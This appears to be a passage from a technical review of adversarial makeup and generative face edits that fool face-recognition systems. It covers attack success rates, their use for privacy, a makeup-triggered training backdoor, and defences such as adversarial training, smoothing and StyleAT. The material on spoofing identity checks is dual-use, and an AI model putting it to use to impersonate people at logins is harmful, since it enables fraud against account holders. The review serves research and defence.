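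The nominal error rates are unreliable too. At an FMR of 1 in 100, about 1% of unedited faces should match the target by chance, but 4.5% did, and 19% did on a second set of pictures. Lyu and colleagues used standard thresholds for these networks, which evidently did not suit the new pictures. They also had only five targets, so one or two with unusually common features could raise the average. Some of an attack's successes on such a test are therefore matches that would have happened without the edit.

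Lyu and colleagues tested whether the dodging effect would persist after printing. They printed edited portraits, photographed the prints and compared the results with other photographs of the same people. On average, the scores fell below the threshold for three of the four networks. They used only five pairs of pictures for each network and did not test impersonation this way.

### Makeup described in words

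CLIP2Protect replaces the reference picture with a phrase such as "red lipstick with purple eyeshadows". It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, to measure how well an image fits the phrase. Shamshad and colleagues search StyleGAN's latent codes for a face that fits the description, matches the target and no longer matches the person's own photograph. They change only the parts of the code that control fine features such as makeup, because changing the parts that control pose and face shape could make the person look like someone else.

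At an FMR of 1 in 100, CLIP2Protect's pictures matched the target 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for AMT-GAN. In a control that redrew the faces with the encoder and generator but without an attack, 5.7% matched the target, compared with 4.6% of the original photographs, so redrawing alone contributed almost nothing to impersonation.

A penalty in the search keeps the new code close to the original, which makes the faces look more realistic but the attack less successful. In one test, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with the normal penalty and 31% with a penalty 50 times as large. Without the penalty, it succeeded 94% of the time, but the faces looked less realistic.

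The choice of makeup mattered much less. Five styles, from "pale" to "red lipstick", gave success rates between 74% and 79%. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that changing the reference makeup had very little effect on 3DAM-GAN. The makeup probably serves mainly to make the computed changes look natural, because its style should matter more if the makeup itself fooled the matcher.

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on who runs them. Lyu and colleagues and Shamshad and colleagues both tested TIP-IM, a pixel-noise method, on celebrity portraits with the same four networks and the same thresholds. It succeeded about 9% of the time in Lyu's test and 45% in Shamshad's. For Adv-Makeup, the eye-shadow attack by Yin and colleagues, the figures were 41% and 14%. The choice of targets and photographs may explain some of these differences, and Lyu and colleagues limited TIP-IM to ten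 steps. When a paper reports that its own new method beats its rivals, the result is therefore weak evidence that the method is better unless the gap is large.

### Diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, the kind of model behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which it then expands.

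*DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of diffusion models against face recognition. A model trained to remove noise may also remove the attack. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* addresses this by learning extra inputs that make the model less likely to do so.

*DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) has two versions. One uses Stable Diffusion to find the parts of a face that identify the person and alters them gradually over several steps of image generation, aiming to leave the picture almost unchanged. The other uses a model with a separate code for high-level features, so it can directly edit features such as age or expression. Le and Carlsson compare the result to a beauty filter.

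*ADV-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, June 2026) reports the highest success rate among these methods. It leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and trains a small add-on for each pair of attacker and target, in 65 steps. A mask limits the edit to the face. The training rewards a picture for passing several matchers' thresholds with a margin, moving in the direction of the target's embedding, and moving away from the attacker's own. A language model that can read images writes a description of the target's features to guide the edit.

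ADV-TGD succeeded 85.9% of the time on average against four networks, each excluded from training when it was the target. The rate was about 90% or higher for three of them but only 63% for FaceNet. In the same comparison, CLIP2Protect reached 61%, and P3-Mask, a pixel-noise method from 2024, reached 70%. Semantic edits are therefore not always stronger than pixel noise, and much of their appeal is that they look better.

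These figures are again for an FMR of 1 in 100, with five targets for each set of photographs. Ahmadieh and Karimian also tested Face++, but they report its similarity scores, not how many pictures would have passed at a strict setting. Each picture took about 88 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

It is also unclear how much the finished pictures still look like the attacker. Ahmadieh and Karimian write that the face "gradually adopts the structural and semantic features" of the target, including the jawline and the shape of the eyes. Their measures of picture quality compare pixels or assess general realism, and do not test whether a friend would still recognise the attacker. If an edit makes the attacker really look like the target, the attack has more in common with a face swap, and a match is less surprising than if the edit only added a little age or makeup.

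### How well BoundStyle works

Shapira and colleagues tested dodging more systematically. They used seven networks, including ArcFace and MagFace versions, and 372 pairs of photographs of the same person. Of these, 216 came from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 156 from another celebrity collection, VGG-Face. They set each network's threshold for an FMR of 1 in 100 and edited one photograph in each pair. Robust accuracy is the share of pairs that the network still accepts after the edit. The table shows the averages when the attacker had full access to the network:

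| Photographs | No edit | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 99.2% | 93.1% | 86.0% | 74.1% | 45.8% |
| VGG-Face | 99.0% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 59.7% | 37.1% |

At the largest budget, the seven networks' robust accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild ranged from 40% to 53%. The transformer, the newest type of network tested, did only slightly better than the others. At a phone's stricter threshold, the networks would probably have rejected more of the edited faces. But people also had trouble recognising many of the faces at the largest budget, so not all of these rejections were clearly mistakes.

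Shapira and colleagues give no result for faces that StyleGAN redrew without an edit, so some of the loss in accuracy could come from imperfect copies. This could explain at most 6 percentage points for Labeled Faces in the Wild, where accuracy was still 93% at the smallest budget, but up to 18 points for VGG-Face. They also report no comparison with random edits of the same size, although random makeup sometimes hid people quite well in the corridor experiment. The search clearly lowers accuracy, which on one network fell from 51% after three rounds to 40% after 30, but it is unknown how much of the earlier fall a random edit would have caused.

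Shapira and colleagues compared BoundStyle with a version of DiffPrivate whose changes also had a fixed limit. With full access, DiffPrivate was the stronger attack when its limit was largest, leaving average accuracies of 35% and 16%. BoundStyle was faster and transferred better.

To measure transfer, they computed each attack on one network and tried it on the other six. If an attack fools the original network 60% of the time and another network 45% of the time, its transfer score is 45/60, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that nothing is lost. The average scores were:

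| Photographs | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| VGG-Face | 0.86 | 0.68 |

DiffPrivate transferred especially poorly between different types of network. The transformer accepted 49% of the pairs when the attack had been computed for the transformer itself, but 90% to 97% when the attack had been computed for convolutional networks, an older design. Stopping DiffPrivate's search earlier did not help, so overfitting to one network probably isn't the reason.

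However, a transfer score is relative to an attack's success on its original network. Multiplying the score by that success rate gives a rough estimate of how often a transferred attack worked. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the result is about 41% for BoundStyle and 28% for DiffPrivate. On VGG-Face, it is about 54% and 57%, so DiffPrivate did at least as well there despite its lower transfer score. A high transfer score can also occur because an edit has made the face hard for anyone to recognise, since every network should then fail together.

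The difference in speed is easier to interpret. On the same graphics processor, BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per picture and DiffPrivate took 79.1. When both had only six seconds, DiffPrivate left one network's accuracy at 98.6%, while BoundStyle cut it to 50.9%. This doesn't show that BoundStyle is stronger, because DiffPrivate has almost no effect in its first ten rounds and needs longer to work. BoundStyle's 8.3 seconds also apparently exclude the time needed to recover the latent codes and adjust the generator. Those steps took about nine days of processor time for the 52,269 pairs of photographs that Shapira and colleagues prepared for training, or 15 seconds per pair.

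Editing speed matters most to defenders, because they need a very large number of edited faces to train a matcher, while an attacker with one photograph can wait a minute for the result.

### Semantic change or hidden noise

An attack that changes a face visibly could still owe its success to pixel noise that nobody sees. Shapira and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence that BoundStyle does not. Three of them compare it with DiffPrivate:

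| Test | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| How fine the changes are (frequency radius containing over 90% of them) | About 15 | About 30 |
| Most that ordinary filters raised robust accuracy | 6 points | 31.5 points |
| Effect on robust accuracy of also training the matcher on pixel noise | −1.2 to +0.9 points | 0 to +9.3 points |

The frequency test subtracted the original picture from the edited one and separated the difference into coarse and fine patterns. A change of lighting or face shape is mostly coarse, while pixel noise is mostly fine. A larger radius means finer patterns.

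The filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression, remove fine detail but leave a person's age and expression visible, so they should weaken an attack only if it depends on fine detail. They weakened DiffPrivate far more than BoundStyle. Training a matcher to resist pixel noise also helped against DiffPrivate but made almost no difference against BoundStyle. All three tests suggest that DiffPrivate relies partly on hidden noise alongside its visible edits.

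Shapira and colleagues collected the changes BoundStyle made to the latent codes and calculated the five directions in which these changes varied most. They looked at the faces that had moved furthest in each direction. One direction made people older, with thinner hair and more beard, and another made them younger, with smoother skin. The other three changed the lighting and nose, the angle of the head, and the width of the face.

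This last result is the weakest, because StyleGAN's codes describe such features anyway, and even random changes to them might appear as ageing or a turned head. The labels also come from looking at a handful of pictures per direction. Together, the other three tests are good evidence that fine noise is not what makes BoundStyle work. They do not prove that the ageing or the new pose alone would be enough, because an edit could also contain smooth, unnamed patterns of light and shade.

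Using a generative model does not guarantee that a facial edit will be free of hidden noise. DiffPrivate also generates its faces with such a model, yet it seems to have produced hidden noise. Ahmadieh and Karimian found that most of their attack's changes were coarse or of medium fineness with Stable Diffusion, but they noticed more pixel noise with FLUX.1, a newer model with a different design.

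### Attacks as privacy protection

Most of these papers describe their methods as protection for the person in the photograph. In Le and Carlsson's scenario, which is typical, companies and police forces collect photographs from social media and use face recognition to link a new picture of someone to their accounts. To prevent this, a user uploads slightly altered photographs that friends still recognise but software does not. The papers emphasise transfer because the user does not know which software will be used.

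There is a good case for such edits, because people have little control over who collects their photographs but can change a picture before they post it, without anyone's permission. Covering or blurring the face would also work, but few people want to post such a picture, and visible noise is unattractive too. A natural-looking edit lets people take part in social media while making it harder for strangers to identify them.

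Some of the test results are encouraging for such users. Lyu and colleagues searched for people in all 13,233 photographs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, which included at least one other picture of each person. The closest match was somebody else in about 7% of searches on average with unedited photographs, and in 87% with 3DAM-GAN's makeup. CLIP2Protect reached 82% in a smaller search, though pixel noise from TIP-IM did almost as well, at 78%. A later version of Liu and colleagues' work, *DiffProtect* (2025), includes a test on a commercial service and a user study of whether the method is useful in practice.

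Many of the methods try to protect privacy through impersonation. Lyu and colleagues explain that a target gives the training a definite goal and makes it easier to hide the original identity. Shamshad and colleagues object that users mainly need dodging, which keeps their photographs on different websites from matching one another. Impersonation could also harm the person whose face serves as the target, because a search might then return their name. Lyu and colleagues mention an "authorized target set", which would avoid this harm if the people in it had agreed to be targets.

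Makeup has limits as a disguise. *PrivacyGAN* (2023) points out that photographs with added makeup don't suit everyone, and that AMT-GAN may fail to process a picture if the face is unclear. Lyu and colleagues concede that many men would not want to use their method. It also produces better pictures of women, because the makeup collection they trained it on contains mostly women.

The more serious problem is that a photograph can stay online for years, while the company that copied it can install better software at any time. Shapira and colleagues found that matchers trained on edited faces could again recognise many people whom these methods were supposed to protect. If DiffPrivate depends partly on fine noise, a website that compresses uploaded pictures might also accidentally remove some of the protection. A user also has to edit every photograph, including those that friends post, because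 one unedited picture may be enough for a match.

The same edited file can protect its subject on a social network and deceive an identity check. Shapira and colleagues mention that people might submit such pictures to social media or when opening an account remotely. The risk to an app depends on whether the file can reach the matcher and still work at the app's threshold, even though the method's inventors meant it for privacy. Most published impersonation rates come from much looser settings.

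### Makeup planted in the training data

Makeup can also be used to attack the matcher's training. In a backdoor attack, someone adds altered pictures to a network's training data so that the network behaves normally until a particular signal appears. *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses a makeup style as the signal and adds it to photographs with a makeup-transfer network. The attacker can alter part of the training data and submit pictures to the network, but cannot interfere with it once it is in use. The attacker does not need a new search for each face, because the network has already learned the wrong response to the makeup. This is a greater risk for companies that rely on outside training data or models than for a phone maker that controls its own. Filtering the finished app's camera feed would not remove the false association from the network.

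## Defences against pixel noise, and training on semantic edits

Most defences for neural networks were designed to resist pixel noise, and they depend on the attack being small. Makeup, ageing and filters usually change a picture much more. A survey by Kilany and Mahfouz lists eleven defences and the attacks that researchers tried on each. Ten of them had been tested only against attacks that add small changes directly to the pixels. The other, a purifier, was also tested against an attack labelled "Semantic".

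### What a noise limit promises

A defence against pixel noise aims to keep the decision the same for every picture within a distance ε of the original:

decision(*x* + δ) = decision(*x*) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the picture and δ is the change, with one number for each colour value. Two measures of the size of δ are common. The per-value distance, or L∞, is the largest change to any single value. The total distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, so one step on a camera's 0 to 255 scale is 1/255. A typical limit on the per-value distance is 8/255, a change that is hard to see.

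*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes empirical defences, which only make harmful noise harder to find, from certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness. If one attack fails against an empirical defence, another may still succeed, and stronger attacks later broke many such defences.

### Adversarial training

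The most successful empirical defence is to train the network on attacked pictures. The usual recipe, which Aleksander Madry and others published in 2018, is to choose the network's internal settings θ so as to

minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where *y* is the correct identity and *L* is the training loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The inner part looks for the most damaging noise within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the network to cope with it.

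Finding the exact worst-case noise is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program starts from random noise within the budget. For each colour value, it calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, then moves the value a small step in that direction. It sets any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. After several rounds, the network trains on the result as if it were an ordinary photograph of the same person.

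With seven rounds of PGD, each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The network also learns only from the changes the search can make. A search limited to 8/255 never produces red lips or an older face, so the network isn't trained to ignore them. Kilany and Mahfouz also note that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

### Randomized smoothing

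Randomized smoothing provably limits the effect of small pixel changes. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the pixels slightly, the distributions of noisy copies for the old and new pictures still overlap so much that the vote cannot change much.

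Cohen and colleagues calculated how far the picture can move before the answer could change. When there are two possible answers and the more common one has probability *p*, the guaranteed distance is

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, Φ⁻¹ is 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. The proof works for any classifier. A one-to-one face check has only two answers, accept and reject, so it could use this method directly.

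Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the answer was right and guaranteed out to the given total distance:

| Guaranteed distance (L2) | Noise added (σ) | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
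| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A distance of 1 is small. It would allow a change of 25/255 to 100 values or 8/255 to about 1,000.

More noise can increase the guaranteed distance, but it also hides the content of the picture. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that a larger guaranteed distance is no use if the guaranteed answer is wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have since certified larger distances by combining smoothing with adversarial training. It also cites several results suggesting that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

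Searching a database is harder to certify than a one-to-one check, because the software compares embeddings rather than choosing from a fixed set of classes. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) adapts smoothing to database search by applying it to the embedding, and guarantees which stored picture is closest. The guarantee still holds only within a limited distance of the original picture.

### Purification

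Purification cleans a picture before it reaches the matcher. The simplest methods are ordinary filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression. The newer DiffPure adds noise to the whole picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attack too. Some systems purify only pictures that a detector has flagged, because altering genuine photographs can cause false rejections.

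Purification has no explicit distance limit, but it relies on the attack being different enough from the face for software to separate them. Fine speckle on a cheek is different from skin, but lipstick looks like a normal part of a photograph, and the software has no information about the lips' original colour.

### Comparing makeup with a noise budget

Makeup can far exceed these limits. For example, ArcFace's crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 colour values. Suppose makeup on the lips and around the eyes changes 5% of them, or about 1,882, by 60/255 each.

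The per-value distance is then 60/255, which is 7.5 times the budget of 8/255. The total distance is

(60/255) × √1,882 ≈ 10.2

This is more than three times the largest distance in the ImageNet table, at which only 12% of pictures had a correct and guaranteed answer. The comparison also makes smoothing look better than it should, because ImageNet networks usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, the same makeup would cover four times as many values and have a total distance of about 20.

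A better classifier would not close this gap. Even if the software gave the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies of the small crop, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is at least 0.99993, which limits the guaranteed distance to about 3.8σ. Reaching 10.2 would require a σ of about 2.7. Pixel brightness ranges only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the face.

Raising the limit for adversarial training can also place contradictory demands on the matcher. Suppose a designer sets the per-value limit to 60/255 so that the makeup fits. All 37,632 values can then change by that much at once, not just the 5% that the makeup changes. If no value differs by more than 120/255 between a photograph of a phone's owner and one of a stranger, the picture halfway between them is within 60/255 of both. The matcher would have to accept this picture because it is close to the owner's,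 and reject it because it is close to the stranger's.

The same conflict arises with total distance. A limit of 10.2 cannot be met if the two photographs are less than 20.4 apart, a typical difference of about 27/255 per value. Two aligned faces with similar skin, hair and lighting could plausibly be that close.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a face still belongs to the same person. Brightening the whole crop by 15/255 produces a total distance of about 11.4, more than the makeup does, but leaves the person easy to recognise. Redrawing the eyes and mouth to look like someone else's could produce a smaller distance. A distance limit large enough to include makeup therefore also includes changes that the matcher should detect.

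### Early tests on semantic edits

Qiu and colleagues tested five defences against SemanticAdv, their 2019 attack that blends an edited attribute into a face. Three were filters: JPEG compression, a slight blur, and feature squeezing, which reduced each colour from 256 levels to 16. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, both SemanticAdv and the pixel-noise attack used for comparison still had high success rates. At 1 in 10,000, SemanticAdv succeeded slightly more often. The filters were evidently weak against noise too, so the test provides little evidence about whether semantic edits are harder to stop.

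The fourth defence, AMI, tries to detect attacks by checking whether the network's answer agrees with recognisable facial features. When set to wrongly flag 10% of normal pictures, it caught 8% of the semantic edits and 12% of the noisy pictures. Flagging 10% of pictures at random would have caught about 10% of each.

The test of adversarial training is more informative. Qiu and colleagues trained one network normally and another with seven rounds of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The table shows how often each network named the right person:

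| Training | No attack | Pixel noise (PGD) | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.3% | – | 0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

The training protected much less against semantic edits than against noise. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 test pictures, so 10% would be three pictures and 46.7% would be fourteen. That gap is probably not due to chance, but the exact rates are unreliable. The networks also only had to tell ten people apart, and a face check that uses a match threshold might behave differently.

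### Newer tests of filters, DiffPure and patches

Shapira and colleagues tested defences against pixel noise on two attacks: BoundStyle, their own attack through StyleGAN's latent codes, and DiffPrivate, which edits faces with a diffusion model. In the tests of filters and DiffPure, the attacker had full access to the matcher but did not know about the defence.

Ordinary filters raised robust accuracy against BoundStyle by at most 6 percentage points, while DiffPure lowered it by up to 6 points. DiffPure raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points.

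Shapira and colleagues suggest that DiffPure works when an attack's changes resemble those that a diffusion model can undo. DiffPrivate also seems to contain hidden noise, which DiffPure could remove. BoundStyle mostly produces an ordinary-looking, slightly different face, which leaves the diffusion model little to remove. Redrawing the picture may only blur some identifying details.

Some of the gains against DiffPrivate are less impressive than they look. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the attack at its largest budget reduced the RepVGG network's robust accuracy to 38.0%, and feature squeezing raised it to 69.9%. But DiffPrivate transfers poorly, and its average transfer score implies that replacing RepVGG with another undefended network would have raised accuracy to about 73%. An attacker who knew about the feature squeezing could also include it in the search, and Shapira and colleagues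 do not report results for such an attack.

Another defence, defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), was designed for attacks such as printed glasses. It trains a matcher on faces partly covered by patches with deliberately misleading patterns. Shapira and colleagues tested it with attackers who had full access to the defended network. Against BoundStyle, DOA lowered robust accuracy in 11 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 6 points. Against DiffPrivate, it usually raised it, by up to 16.7 points, though most of the gains were under 10. The patches are large and easy to see, well beyond the usual noise budget, but training on them evidently does not prepare a matcher for edits that make a face look older or wider.

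### How StyleAT trains a matcher

StyleAT, Shapira and colleagues' defence, is a form of adversarial training in which the inner search can change a latent code as well as pixels. It takes a trained face matcher and trains it further on 52,269 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person.

Each batch contains 32 pairs and goes through three branches:

1. The clean branch uses the original photographs, so that the matcher does not forget how to recognise ordinary faces.
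2. The latent branch edits one photograph in each pair with BoundStyle, pushing its embedding away from that of the unedited photograph.
3. The pixel branch takes the edited face and adds noise with two rounds of PGD and a per-value budget of 24/255. This prepares the matcher for attacks that combine a visible edit with hidden noise.

Each branch has its own loss, and all three use triplets, as FaceNet did. The anchor *a* is the original, edited or noisy photograph, depending on the branch. The positive *p* is the other photograph of the same person, and the negative *n* shows somebody else. The loss is

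max(0, sim(*n*, *a*) − sim(*p*, *a*) + μ)

where sim is the similarity of the two embeddings and μ is a safety margin. The program chooses as *n* the stranger in the batch who looks most like the anchor to the matcher, because most other strangers would give a loss of zero, as in FaceNet's training. It makes this choice after the edit, which can change who looks most similar.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

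*L* = λ₁ *L*(clean) + λ₂ *L*(latent) + λ₃ *L*(pixel)

Shapira and colleagues found the weights, which add up to one, by trial and error. They were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG.

To save time, training uses a weak version of BoundStyle with three rounds instead of 30. Three rounds already cause most of the damage that 30 do. Training goes through all the pairs eight times, which requires more than 400,000 edits. At DiffPrivate's speed of 79 seconds per picture, the edits alone would take about 48 days on eight graphics processors, while the weak version should need about half a day.

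Training one matcher took about four days on eight processors, and finding good settings required several runs. This excludes the one-time preparation of latent codes and generators. Once trained, the matcher is no slower than before, whereas smoothing has to classify many copies of each picture and DiffPure has to run a diffusion model.

### What the training achieved

The table shows robust accuracy against the full 30-round BoundStyle when the attacker had complete access to the defended matcher. A larger β allows a larger edit. The networks' thresholds gave an FMR of 1 in 100.

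| Photographs and network | Defence | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, ResNet | None | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| | DOA | 94.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| | StyleAT | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, RepVGG | None | 92.6% | 83.3% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| | DOA | 93.1% | 84.3% | 72.7% | 34.5% |
| | StyleAT | 97.2% | 92.1% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
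| VGG-Face, ResNet | None | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| | DOA | 82.7% | 69.9% | 55.8% | 28.9% |
| | StyleAT | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | None | 80.8% | 71.2% | 60.3% | 32.0% |
| | DOA | 79.5% | 73.7% | 57.0% | 27.6% |
| | StyleAT | 89.1% | 80.8% | 69.9% | 35.7% |

StyleAT helped in every case, and the matchers still accepted more than 99% of unedited pairs. On Labeled Faces in the Wild at β = 2, it roughly halved the attack's success, and the ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 70.8% to 84.3%. On VGG-Face at β = 3, the same network improved only from 34.6% to 35.3%, or one more pair out of 156.

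The largest gain in this table is 15.3 points. Shapira and colleagues report larger gains against BoundStyle, up to 28.6 points in their introduction and 33.3 in their results. These must come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence, so they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Sampling error could explain some of the smaller differences. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the 95% confidence intervals with and without StyleAT do not overlap at β = 1.5 or above, but on VGG-Face they overlap at every budget. The size of the benefit on VGG-Face is therefore uncertain, though overlapping intervals don't rule out an effect, especially as the same photographs appear in both tests and the differences all point the same way.

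Some of the largest edits may also be unfair tests. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants were right about 85% of the time for unedited pairs. For same-person pairs with a BoundStyle edit, they were right 65% of the time at β = 1, 48% at β = 2 and 33% at β = 3. Even the undefended matchers accepted more of the edited pairs than people did. If most people think an edited face belongs to somebody else, a matcher that rejects it has not clearly made a mistake. The improvements at the smaller budgets are therefore the most meaningful.

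The same problem affects the training, which uses a budget of 3. It teaches the matcher to accept many faces that people would not recognise, which could make the matcher more likely to confuse people who look alike. Shapira and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on unedited pairs at an FMR of 1 in 100, but they do not report results at the stricter settings that phones and banks use. They also tested only dodging on the defended matchers, so it is unknown whether StyleAT makes impersonation harder or easier.

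### Does it work against an attack it has not seen?

StyleAT also raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. The largest gain with full access was 20.9 points, for RepVGG on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The matcher may have learned something general about semantic edits, but that would explain only part of the gain.

Shapira and colleagues also trained a ResNet without the pixel branch. The table compares it with the full method and with DOA, on Labeled Faces in the Wild:

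| DiffPrivate budget | No defence | StyleAT without pixel branch | Full StyleAT | DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% | 42.6% |

Without the pixel branch, the gain was between 4 and 8 points. The pixel branch added 7 to 9 points, which was about half the total gain at the smallest of these budgets and about two thirds at the other two. DOA did almost as well as the full method at budgets of 4 and 5, although it used no semantic edits. Much of StyleAT's success against DiffPrivate therefore probably comes from resisting hidden noise.

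The remaining 4 to 8 points are modest evidence that training on StyleGAN's edits also helps against edits from a different kind of generator. A stronger test would use an attack that makes visible changes, adds no hidden noise and does not use StyleGAN. Real makeup is one option, but Shapira and colleagues tested only edited image files.

### Attempts to prove resistance to semantic edits

StyleAT offers no guarantee, which matters because a network can look almost perfectly safe when tested with one attack and still be vulnerable to another. In an earlier experiment, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) used two search methods to attack the same ArcFace network on 5,000 faces generated by StyleGAN. They allowed changes to five features: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. One method found only three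 successful edits within the permitted range. The other, a version of PGD, fooled the network for about 15% of the faces.

Pérez and colleagues defined the permitted range by looking at StyleGAN's pictures and judging how far each feature could change before the face seemed to belong to someone else. An edit was within the range if

√[ (pose/0.5)² + (age/0.5)² + (gender/0.2)² + (smile/0.8)² + (glasses/0.5)² ] ≤ 1

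where each name stands for the distance moved in that direction of the latent space. An edit could use the whole allowance for one feature or smaller amounts of several. Half the allowance for pose and half for smile, for example, gives √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. This solves one problem with pixel distance, because the limit can be generous about a smile and strict about features that matter more to identity.

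They then applied randomized smoothing to these features. The program generated 10,000 versions of each face by randomly changing pose, age and the other features instead of adding noise to the pixels. It then counted how often the matcher gave the same answer. The formula is essentially the one Cohen and colleagues proved, but the guaranteed distance is now measured in terms of facial features.

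The share of faces with a correct and guaranteed answer throughout the permitted range was "remarkably low". Pérez and colleagues concluded that stronger attacks could fool the matchers, but the low share doesn't establish this. Smoothing uses only the vote counts and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else, so it can fail to certify a matcher that no permitted edit would fool. The matchers may therefore be more robust than the figures suggest.

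Such a guarantee would also cover only changes that StyleGAN can produce in the five chosen directions. The directions are not fully separate, so changing one feature can affect another. To use the method at a login, an app would have to find a latent code for each selfie and generate thousands of variants. Shapira and colleagues mention smoothing in the latent space as a possible next step for StyleAT. Their training might make smoothing more effective, since a matcher that accepts more of the random variants would get a larger guaranteed distance.

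*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCert, a system that checks edits to one feature at a time without random sampling. GCert trains a generator so that moving along a straight line in its latent space smoothly changes a chosen feature without changing the others. The generator and the matcher consist of simple operations that turn the line into a chain of straight segments. Software can check each segment, so it covers every edit along the line.

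They tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, using 100 pairs. The table shows what share of the edits provably left the decision unchanged, as a lower and an upper limit:

| Feature changed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

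The last row shows that at least 30% of the eye edits changed the decision, so the method proves a weakness to these edits. It also proves that nearly all the edits to the direction of the face were harmless, but this is not a guarantee for every picture.

These pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, about a third of the number of pixels in ArcFace's crop. Yuan and colleagues say that faces of 256 by 256 pixels are too large for existing certification tools. The method also checks only one line at a time, whereas BoundStyle can change age, pose and lighting together, so a matcher could pass the test for each feature and still fail when several change at once.

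The earlier paper *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) tested software that describes faces rather than identifying people. It proved that adding a moustache would not change the software's answers for 30 of 40 attributes, such as whether the person was bald or young.

### What this means for people who edit their photos

A better defence against dodging also makes it easier to recognise people who edited their photographs for privacy. Tests by Shapira and colleagues show how large this effect could be.

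An attacker at a login can study the defence before making the edit, but somebody who posts a photograph cannot know what software a company will later use on it. Tests in which the attacker did not know about the defence therefore overstate security, but they are realistic for privacy. In one of these tests, RepVGG recognised 38.0% of the people whose photographs had the strongest DiffPrivate edit when it was undefended, and 88.9% after StyleAT training. When the attacker had full access to the trained matcher, it recognised only 50.0%.

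These rates come from one-to-one comparisons at an FMR of 1 in 100. A company searching millions of photographs would need a stricter threshold, so it would miss more of the edited ones. Still, it could train its matcher once and then search every picture it had already collected, including those their owners cannot replace.

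## Detecting deceptive makeup and injected images

Training such as StyleAT makes a matcher steadier, so that it still recognises a face after an edit. Another line of defence leaves the matcher alone and refuses pictures that look suspicious. An app can check whether the face is live, whether the person is disguised, and whether the picture came unaltered from the camera. None of these checks shows whether the account's owner is actually there:

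| What reaches the software | Live face? | Disguised? | Unaltered camera picture? | Owner present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in everyday makeup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owner with a beauty filter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Printed photo of the owner | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stranger made up as the owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stranger who happens to look like the owner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
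| Injected video of the owner | No | No | No | No |

### Is the face live?

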